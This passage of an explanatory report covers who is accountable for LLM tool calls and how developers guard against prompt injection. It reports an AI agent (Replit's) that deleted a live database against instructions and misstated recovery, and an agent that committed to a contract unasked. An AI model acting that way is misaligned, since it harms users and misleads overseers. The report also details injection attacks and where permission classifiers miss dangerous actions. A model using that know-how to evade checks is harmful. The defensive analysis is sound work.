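People inside these organisations may also stop looking for the risks. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often regarded responsible AI as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus blame modularity, the practice of building systems from parts that people can use without understanding how they work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also splits up the knowledge that people would need to take responsibility for the whole. Function calling is modular in this way, because the provider doesn't need to know how `issue_refund` works and the shop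 doesn't need to know why the model called it. With only 27 interviews, the study is better evidence of how engineers come to hold this attitude than of how common it is.

### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

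The experts rated each group's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Users and members of the public affected by AI received moderate ratings at most, although the experts considered these two groups the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

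These ratings are evidence against leaving most of the work to developers' customers, but they don't settle who should answer for a mistaken refund. The experts rated broad risks, such as cyberattacks and the concentration of power, not individual tool calls. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. A model provider can do a great deal to make a model resist injection but almost nothing to check the price of a mug.

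Saeri and colleagues add that the responsible parties may have poor incentives. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to society. They point out that aviation and medicine address similar problems through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, and that AI has few comparable mechanisms.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five conditions that a division of duties has to meet before it makes anyone safer:

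1. It states each duty precisely.
2. Whoever has a duty is able to perform it.
3. That party has the information it needs.
4. Somebody checks the work.
5. Failure costs the party that could have prevented it.

If the shop is told only to confirm consequential actions, it has to guess whether an apology email counts. A precise duty would be to get the clerk's approval for every refund above £20 and every email to an address that isn't in the order record. Providers' duties can be vague too. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection but doesn't specify how much is too much. It also wants exactly one accountable party for each component, a good rule that is hard to follow. One part of its framework gives suppliers of agent software the primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, while another makes the application developer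 accountable for the application's safety systems. A shop using such software could reasonably wonder who is accountable for the code that runs `issue_refund`.

A precise duty is useless if the responsible party can't carry it out. The shop can limit what a hijacked model can do, for example by letting `send_email` write only to the customer whose message the clerk opened. But it can't make the model immune to hidden instructions, so it couldn't fulfil a duty to prevent prompt injection altogether. The clerk can judge the size of a refund but can't see instructions hidden in white text on a white background. Duties also take skill to carry out, so a safe default may protect a one-person shop better than a long list of duties.

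To decide how tightly to restrict its functions, the shop needs to know how often its model follows injected instructions when given tools like these. The provider may know this but not share it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as a likely reason why suppliers don't pass knowledge of risks down the supply chain. A supplier may also be unaware of a risk it has created, or the risk may appear only when somebody combines several suppliers' products. The shop's functions are an example, because `send_email` becomes much more dangerous once the same model can also read strangers' messages and look up orders.

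Someone has to check that each party carries out its duties, or those duties are effectively optional. AWS gives customers documentation about its controls that they can use in their own evaluations, and CoSAI lists evidence that each party should produce. A model provider would supply the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack the model. An organisation with highly autonomous agents would test its kill switch every month or after each deployment. The shop could run a simpler test, such as sending itself a message with hidden instructions each month to see whether any order records leak. Someone would still have to check that the shop ran the test, and the provider usually can't see enough of the shop's software to do that.

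Assigning the cost of failure is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose criminals use the stolen order records to defraud the shop's customers. If the customers bear the loss, neither company has a direct financial reason to improve. If the shop bears it all, the shop will restrict `send_email`, but the provider has less reason to train a more resistant model, beyond protecting its reputation and business. If the provider bears it all, the shop loses nothing by leaving `send_email` unrestricted. The incentives work best when each company pays for what it could have prevented, which is difficult to arrange when either could have stopped the same email. CoSAI's framework leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

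## How can developers keep requested actions safe, and how many do it?

The shop can't retrain the model, but its own program receives every tool call before anything happens. Microsoft's training page *Use the functions tool* tells developers never to trust a call's arguments blindly, to log calls and to require explicit authorisation for high-impact actions. Most of this takes only ordinary code. A web shop already has to assume that whatever a visitor types into a form may be nonsense or an attack, and it can treat the model's output the same way.

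### Why a valid call can still be wrong

Suppose the attacker is a customer who bought a £240 coffee machine in order A-1077 and is perfectly happy with it. The customer writes to the shop about a late parcel and hides a sentence in white text telling the assistant to refund order A-1077 in full. If the model obeys, the shop's program receives a call to `issue_refund` with these arguments:

```json
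{"order_id": "A-1077", "amount": 240.00}
```

Both fields are present and have the right type. The order exists, and £240 is what the customer paid. If the machine had arrived broken, the call for a legitimate refund would look the same, because a call doesn't include the reason the model made it. To tell the two apart, the program needs facts from outside the call, such as who is asking and how much they have already been refunded.

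The shop can collect some of these facts before the model runs. When the clerk opens a message, the shop's code creates a task record. It takes the clerk's identity from the login session and the customer's identity from the account that sent the message. The model can't change this record. The code that handles refunds could then look like this:

```python
def handle_refund(call, task):
    args = check_schema(call.arguments)      # right fields, right types
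    order = orders.find(args.order_id)

    if order is None or order.customer != task.customer:
        return "Error: this customer has no such order."
    if not 0 < args.amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
        return "Error: amount exceeds what is left to refund."

    recent = refunds_in_last_30_days(task.customer)
    if recent + args.amount > 20 or auto_refunds_today() + args.amount > 300:
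        return hold_for_approval("issue_refund", args, task)

    return run_and_log("issue_refund", args, task)
```

The £18.50 refund for the broken mug passes every check and runs automatically. The mistaken refund of £185 fails because the whole order cost £37. The refund for the coffee machine waits for the clerk.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice on identity for a furniture retailer's chatbot. A customer might get a badly built chatbot to return someone else's order. The paper suggests asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to start a return, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

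The £20 limit applies to a customer's total refunds in a month. If it applied to each call separately, the owner of the coffee machine could collect the £240 in twelve refunds of £20. The program also has to process calls one at a time, or it could approve twelve simultaneous calls before recording any of the refunds.

The daily limit of £300 protects the shop from someone with many accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. For the shop's automatic refunds, this is £300 a day. The owner can decide whether that loss is acceptable without knowing how the model works.

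### Giving the assistant less to misuse

Under the principle of *least privilege*, each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. The shop could remove the recipient argument from `send_email` and have its own code address every email to the customer in the task record, which would prevent message 311 from causing order records to be sent to a stranger.

That isn't enough, because the attacker is the customer in the task record, and the hidden text could ask for the records in the reply. The shop therefore also has to make `lookup_order` reject any order that belongs to someone else, so that the model never receives other customers' records and can't leak them. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases. Even if the agent needs approval before it sends a message, it has already read the sensitive records, and the data may get out another way.

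The shop can apply the principle at other levels too. The database account behind `lookup_order` should be able to read orders but not change them. When the clerk asks only for a summary of the inbox, the application can leave `issue_refund` out of the request. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting imports only the tools a developer lists from an MCP server, so the shop could use the courier's `track_parcel` without `redirect_parcel`.

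*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested least privilege on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in simulated settings, such as a bank, and hides attackers' instructions in the data its tools return. When GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, could call every function, 48% of attacks succeeded. The figure fell to 7% when seL4, a small operating-system kernel, blocked every function that the user's task didn't need. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks with the blocking and 68% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

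Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the task needed. About half of them called `send_money`, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. Limiting functions stopped most attacks, but only a check on the arguments could have stopped these. The 7% is a best case, because Alhindi took the list of permitted functions from the benchmark's own solution to each task. A developer who has to choose the functions before knowing the task would probably allow more.

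### Holding a call for approval

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it can change data, whether its effects can be reversed and how much money is involved. It recommends human oversight for actions such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, at least until the developer has more confidence in the agent. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes a similar scale, but with an independent means of verification for the riskiest actions. The shop might let the clerk approve a £240 refund but require a manager's approval for anything above £500.

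OpenAI's guide also shows how to filter incoming messages, using the example of a user who tells the assistant to refund $1,000 to their account. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK runs these filters at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but a refund could go through before the filter finishes, so developers should make any function that moves money wait for the filter.

When the program holds a call, the clerk should see the exact function and arguments. *Human-in-the-loop*, from the French model provider Mistral, describes a setting called `requires_confirmation` that pauses calls much as OpenAI's approvals for MCP tools do. In Mistral's Python SDK, the setting also works for the developer's own functions, so an application can hold `book_flight` and let `get_weather` run.

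The shop's program should store the call it showed the clerk and run that stored copy. If it asked the model to produce the call again, the arguments might change. It should also repeat the checks, since the clerk might approve a refund an hour after the customer has already received one:

```python
def on_approve(pending_id, clerk):
    p = pending.remove(pending_id)           # each approval works once
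    if not still_valid(p.args, p.task):
        return "Error: the order has changed. Ask again."
    return run_and_log(p.function, p.args, p.task, approved_by=clerk)
```

Developers sometimes build approval steps that fail to block rejected actions. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested 59 public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In four of them, the protected action went ahead after a person had chosen Reject. Three of the four never checked the person's answer. The fourth had a branch for rejections, but that branch set the status to "Approved".

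Deng and colleagues also ran a banking test with Agno, a framework for building agents. A person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then settled before the transfer ran. The transfer broke the condition in all four trials with each of three models. CrewAI, another framework, had the opposite problem in a stress test, where half of the approved actions never ran after a pause. In the shop, this would leave a customer waiting for a refund that the clerk believes has gone out. None of this code ensures that the clerk reads the request carefully.

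### Logs and undo

In the shop's code, `run_and_log` records the clerk, the customer, the message, the arguments, the approver and the result. OpenAI recommends keeping similar records that trace the work from whoever started it to its final effect. A log can't stop the first theft, but if the shop discovers hidden text in one message, it can use the log to find every refund and email that came from the same sender's messages.

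Developers can also make actions reversible where possible. The shop could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, send the day's refunds to the bank at closing time and mark orders as cancelled instead of deleting them. The clerk would then have time to notice a mistake. This doesn't help once data has leaked, because the shop can't make a stranger forget a customer's address.

### Designs for when the model is fooled

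The safeguards so far check individual calls. Other designs restrict how text from outsiders can influence the model's actions in the first place. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest to apply. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
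- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The shop's assistant has all three properties, so Meta would require supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The shop could also remove one of the properties. For example, it could remove the third by having the assistant only draft replies and refunds for the clerk to send.

Developers can also separate reading from acting, as OpenAI's MCP guide suggests for web searches and private customer records. In the shop, the model would first receive the customer's message without any functions, and return an order number and a problem chosen from a fixed list. The shop's code would check the format of both. In a second request, the model would receive these two values and the functions, but not the message. Hidden text in the message could still cause a wrong value, such as "broken" for a machine that works, but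 its instructions couldn't reach the request that includes the functions. However, the assistant could no longer handle questions that don't fit the list.

Meta gives no measured results for its rule, and points out that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Alhindi's experiment with a simulated accounts department gives some evidence on both the rule and the separation. Five agents shared the work of paying suppliers, and each satisfied the Rule of Two on its own. But the agent that read email passed text to the others. In 23 of 40 runs, an attacker's note reached the coordinating agent, which changed a supplier's bank details in seven of those runs.

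Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a conventional program that extracted four fields from each invoice, and the attack failed in all 40 runs. The test used only one team and one malicious email, but it shows why a developer has to apply the rule to the whole system, not to each agent separately.

### Deciding on the steps before reading the message

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that share the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. In the *action-selector* design, the model turns a request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the results. Hidden text in those results can't affect the model, but the assistant can do little more than match requests to actions on a fixed list. In the *plan-then-execute* design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. An injection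 in that data can't add a call to the list, but it can change the content of an email the model had already planned to send.

They argue for these designs with worked examples instead of benchmark scores. They also doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with the current kind of language model, so each design limits what an agent can do.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea furthest. A planning model sees the clerk's request and the descriptions of the functions, but not the customer's message, and writes a program. For the shop, part of it might be:

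```python
msg   = read_message(311)
facts = reader("Which order and item? Is it broken?", msg)
order = lookup_order(facts.order_id)
if facts.broken:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price_of(facts.item))
```

Here `reader` is a second model that reads the message but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. The interpreter uses these labels to apply security policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions that run whenever the program calls a tool. The shop could write a policy that refuses a refund if the order number came from a message whose sender didn't place the order.

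CaMeL guarantees that hidden text can't add a step to the program, but the text can still influence which of the existing steps run, for example by making `facts.broken` true. The coffee machine's owner could do the same without hidden text, by lying that the machine is broken. The shop therefore still needs its refund limits.

The planning model also has to allow in advance for what the message might contain. "Please deal with message 311" could lead to a refund, a replacement or a change of address, and the program can only take the actions that the planning model included.

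In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. But on a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. No attack succeeded against one of these, GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks that adapt to their target might succeed.

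In every attack that got past CaMeL, one agent included text from an outsider in its instructions to another agent, and the second agent treated those instructions as coming from its user. In a demonstration, a note hidden in a database caused three CaMeL agents to email details of job applicants to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and outside data separately between agents, after which no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

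CaMeL works less well with small models, which a company might choose because they are cheap or can run on its own computers. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several defences on 15 models with downloadable weights, 13 of them small. One defence, Progent, has the agent's own model write a policy for which calls to allow. In the paper's own defence, also called CapLite, ordinary code makes that decision. It allows an action only if the user's request includes every argument that determines whom or what the action affects, such as the recipient or the amount. The table gives averages across all 15 models on AgentDojo.

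| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

The models often wrote bad policies for Progent, so attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. With CaMeL, they often wrote programs that didn't run, which is safer but leaves the work undone. CapLite stopped all 13,935 attacks, but an agent using it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent.

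It would also suit the shop poorly. "Please deal with message 311" contains no order number or amount, so CapLite would have to ask the clerk about every refund. If the clerk typed "refund £18.50 on order A-1042", the refund could go ahead, but the clerk would already have done most of the work. I expect a small shop would benefit more from strict limits on its four functions than from CaMeL or CapLite, since those limits are simple to set up and still let the assistant read its messages.

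### What application code can't judge

The shop's program can check that an email goes to the right customer, but it can't easily check whether the text is appropriate. The assistant might promise a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer, or blame the customer for the broken mug. CaMeL and CapLite don't solve this, because both leave the wording of a message to a model. The shop could have a second model screen each email, but an attacker may be able to fool that one too. It could also restrict the assistant to approved templates, which are safe but make replies stiff.

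Harm spread over several permitted calls is also hard to catch with code. A dishonest clerk could refund £18 to each of 15 friends in a day and stay within both limits. Kasneci and Kasneci describe the same weakness in long conversations, where an attacker can divide a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps, and they recommend assessing the whole sequence. The shop could look for clerks who issue unusually many refunds, but it would have to choose a threshold, and an honest clerk could exceed it on a busy day.

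A call can be within every limit and still not be part of the job. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to continue its work. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. The developer can require approval for new commitments, but only if they thought of this case beforehand.

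### What developers do in practice

The best evidence on how many developers build such safeguards comes from open-source projects. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub.

Of the 156 projects whose agents could affect outside services over a network, 143 (92%) had approval or authorisation controls, and 102 (65%) had rules about which actions to permit. Of the 153 whose agents could access files, 107 (70%) had a sandbox or another form of isolation.

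These figures probably make practice look better than it is. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard was present, not whether it worked, and they counted login checks on an API as approval, along with requests for a person's approval. A project could also protect one route to an action and leave another open. They found cases that needed review in 123 projects, where an action checked in one mode might be reachable without that check in another, such as an automatic mode, but they didn't confirm that these were vulnerabilities.

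Testing was much weaker. While 137 projects had conventional software tests, only eight (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Without such tests, a developer may never find out that hidden text can get around an approval step. The sample consists of popular public projects, many of them for programming, so a private customer-service assistant could be better or worse.

Companies that sell tools for building agents don't always publish test results either. The *Agent Builder* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, covers a visual tool that OpenAI released in October 2025. The entry lists an approval step and filters that developers can add to their workflows, but under safety evaluations and third-party testing it reports "None found". OpenAI may have run tests without publishing them, but a shop choosing this product would have had no published figures on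 how well its safeguards work.

### Accidents in deployed applications

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for customers. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,000 executives. It also incorrectly told him that the data could not be recovered.

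Nothing in the software enforced Lemkin's instruction, and the agent had access to the live database while it was still developing the application. No safeguard separated the real database from a test database that the agent could safely damage.

Replit, not Lemkin, added that safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and that the company had begun separating the two databases automatically. The company also started work on a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing anything.

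Limiting an agent's access could have prevented an attack that Alhindi describes. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read a public report of a software problem, which contained instructions to copy data from private projects into a public one. The agent followed them, and could do so because its access token worked for all of the user's projects. With a token restricted to the public project, it would have had no private data to copy.

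## Does asking the user to confirm prevent harmful actions?

In 2023 OpenAI advised developers to have the user confirm any action that affects the outside world. In the online shop, this works only if the clerk sees the action that will run, understands what it will do, pays attention to the question and is free to refuse. The shop's programmer can ensure the first condition by storing the exact call shown to the clerk and running that copy. The other three depend on the clerk, and a clerk with forty unanswered messages has a strong reason to press Approve without checking.

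Researchers studied how people respond to such prompts long before language models used them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarise some of this work in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A 2012 study found that few Android users attended to or understood the permissions that apps requested during installation. In a 2010 field experiment, people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembled familiar boilerplate. Psychologists use the term *habituation* for this weakening response to something seen repeatedly. A 2013 field study of browser warnings was more encouraging, finding that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

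An agent can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session, and users may stop reading the requests, which is known as *approval fatigue*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents that work on users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine command, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

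In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked for an "always allow" option in ChatGPT because constant confirmations made connections to outside tools unusable for continuous work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

### Anthropic's experiment

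Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an optional *auto mode*, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. In August the company made it the default for many customers and published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect.

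The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, which implies that fatigue was not the main problem. These figures also imply that requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have helped very little. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so detection would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

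Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, and the experiment has limits that matter for the shop. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted and may have been less careful than usual. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Shell commands are also harder to read than "Refund £240 to the customer", which a clerk understands immediately.

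Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of requests in a test on internal traffic. Boredom can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is software.

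Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid confirmation prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the figures cover only flagged sessions.

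### Five dangerous commands

Suppose an agent proposes five dangerous commands in one session, and missing one command doesn't change a reviewer's chance of missing the next. A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands has about a 48% chance (0.864⁵) of missing all five, and so a 52% chance of catching at least one. The classifier has about a 56% chance (0.89⁵) of blocking all five.

| Reviewer | Catches one command | Catches at least one of five | Catches all five |
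|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13.6% | 52% | 0.005% |
| Classifier | 89% | 99.998% | 56% |

The relevant column depends on the harm. If the five commands are steps in one theft, catching any of them may be enough to expose it. If each command deletes a different database, the reviewer has to catch all five, and even the classifier misses at least one 44% of the time.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. At the other extreme, 13.6% of people might catch every dangerous command while the rest catch none, so the chance of catching at least one would stay at 13.6% however many commands the agent proposed. Fatigue also matters. At the 5% rate for long sessions, the chance of catching at least one of five is only 23%. The classifier's mistakes are probably related too, since it may misjudge slightly different versions of the same command, and an attacker could look for such commands. However,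 a person who catches one dangerous command will probably read the next request more carefully.

### What the approval screen leaves out

Even an attentive person can make the wrong choice if the approval screen shows only the next step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to fill a file called `report.csv` with the invoices' raw rows. The agent then asks permission to send this file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier, which an ordinary approval screen doesn't show.

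In their November 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
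| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log. It showed the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and a note above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It didn't label the request a violation, so the participant still had to judge whether it was one.

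Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

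Even with the best confirmation screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Each decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the simplest screen, so a hundred approvals a day would take almost an hour.

### People outside programming

Anthropic's testers may have done worse than people do in everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

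Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven actions. Of these participants, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip. About a third approved each of the actions that spent money, deleted a file or read private data.

This is far better than 13.6%, but the tasks differ. Yan described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants were often reminded to be careful. Some of the actions were also fairly harmless, and a user who let the assistant call the airport, for example, may have been glad of the help.

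In a second group, a model handled some actions automatically and referred the others to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Although these participants saw 10 requests instead of 18, they blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the people who decided on every action.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a developer can't judge a confirmation step by whether users feel in control.

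### How a permission classifier decides

A *permission classifier* is a model that allows or blocks a tool call in place of a human approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's version. Ordinary code first allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project. Most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, because injected instructions arrive in them. In a fast first stage, the classifier outputs a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent usually tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in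 a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Suppose the shop used such a system. The classifier would receive the clerk's request, "please deal with message 311", and a call that emails 41 customers' records to an unknown address. It could catch this without seeing the hidden text, because nothing the clerk wrote covers sending records to a stranger. The false refund for the working coffee machine would be harder to catch, because refunds are a normal part of dealing with messages and the classifier couldn't read what the customer had written.

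Anthropic measured the classifier's *false positives*, which are harmless actions it blocks, and its *false negatives*, which are dangerous actions it allows.

| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

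The second stage makes the system usable but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

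Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, though few people in its experiment reviewed carefully.

In a later test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without permission checks, so the test is weak evidence about the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more useful test by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

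### When nobody has stated the limits

An independent test found much higher error rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on software maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark treated only the user's own files as authorized for deletion.

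Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The three checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. The samples are small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people would have done better.

The result differs from Anthropic's 89% because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas many of the actions in this benchmark looked ordinary and broke a rule that nobody had stated. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output, so no reviewer could have enforced them.

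Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. The checkers now approved between 8% and 26% of the same 143 actions and blocked at most 3% of permitted ones. When the agents received the rules and restarted the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The shop could therefore benefit more from a written rule that the assistant may refund only the sender's own orders than from a second reviewer. The shop's code can also enforce that rule without any model.

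### From the user to the provider's model

OpenAI's 2023 advice was to have the user confirm an action before the model took it. In auto mode, another model, which the provider chooses and supplies, reviews the action instead. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* named Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual classifier, so one company normally supplied both the agent and its reviewer.

The user's authority over individual actions shrinks as well. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing model can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This could protect a user who has been tricked, but it also means that the user's confirmation no longer guarantees the action will go ahead.

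Automated review is now the default in several products:

- **Claude Code:** Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. In September, Anthropic's default was still manual approval for non-interactive runs and for the Agent SDK.
- **Cowork:** In Anthropic's agent for office work, new tasks start with automatic approval on Pro, Max and Team, but not on Enterprise, according to Anthropic.
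- **Managed Agents:** Automated review isn't the API's default, but since 4 November Anthropic has selected it for a new agent's built-in tools when a developer uses the setup guide in Claude Code.
- **Codex:** The user was the default reviewer as of May 2026, as Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, explains. Auto-review was optional.

The extension to office work goes beyond the published evidence, since Anthropic notes that its August data is about Claude Code. None of these defaults covers an ordinary function call, so a permission classifier would check the shop's refunds only if the shop added one.

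Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To do so, a user has to notice when one is coming, even though the agent no longer asks about most actions.

### Fewer and better confirmations

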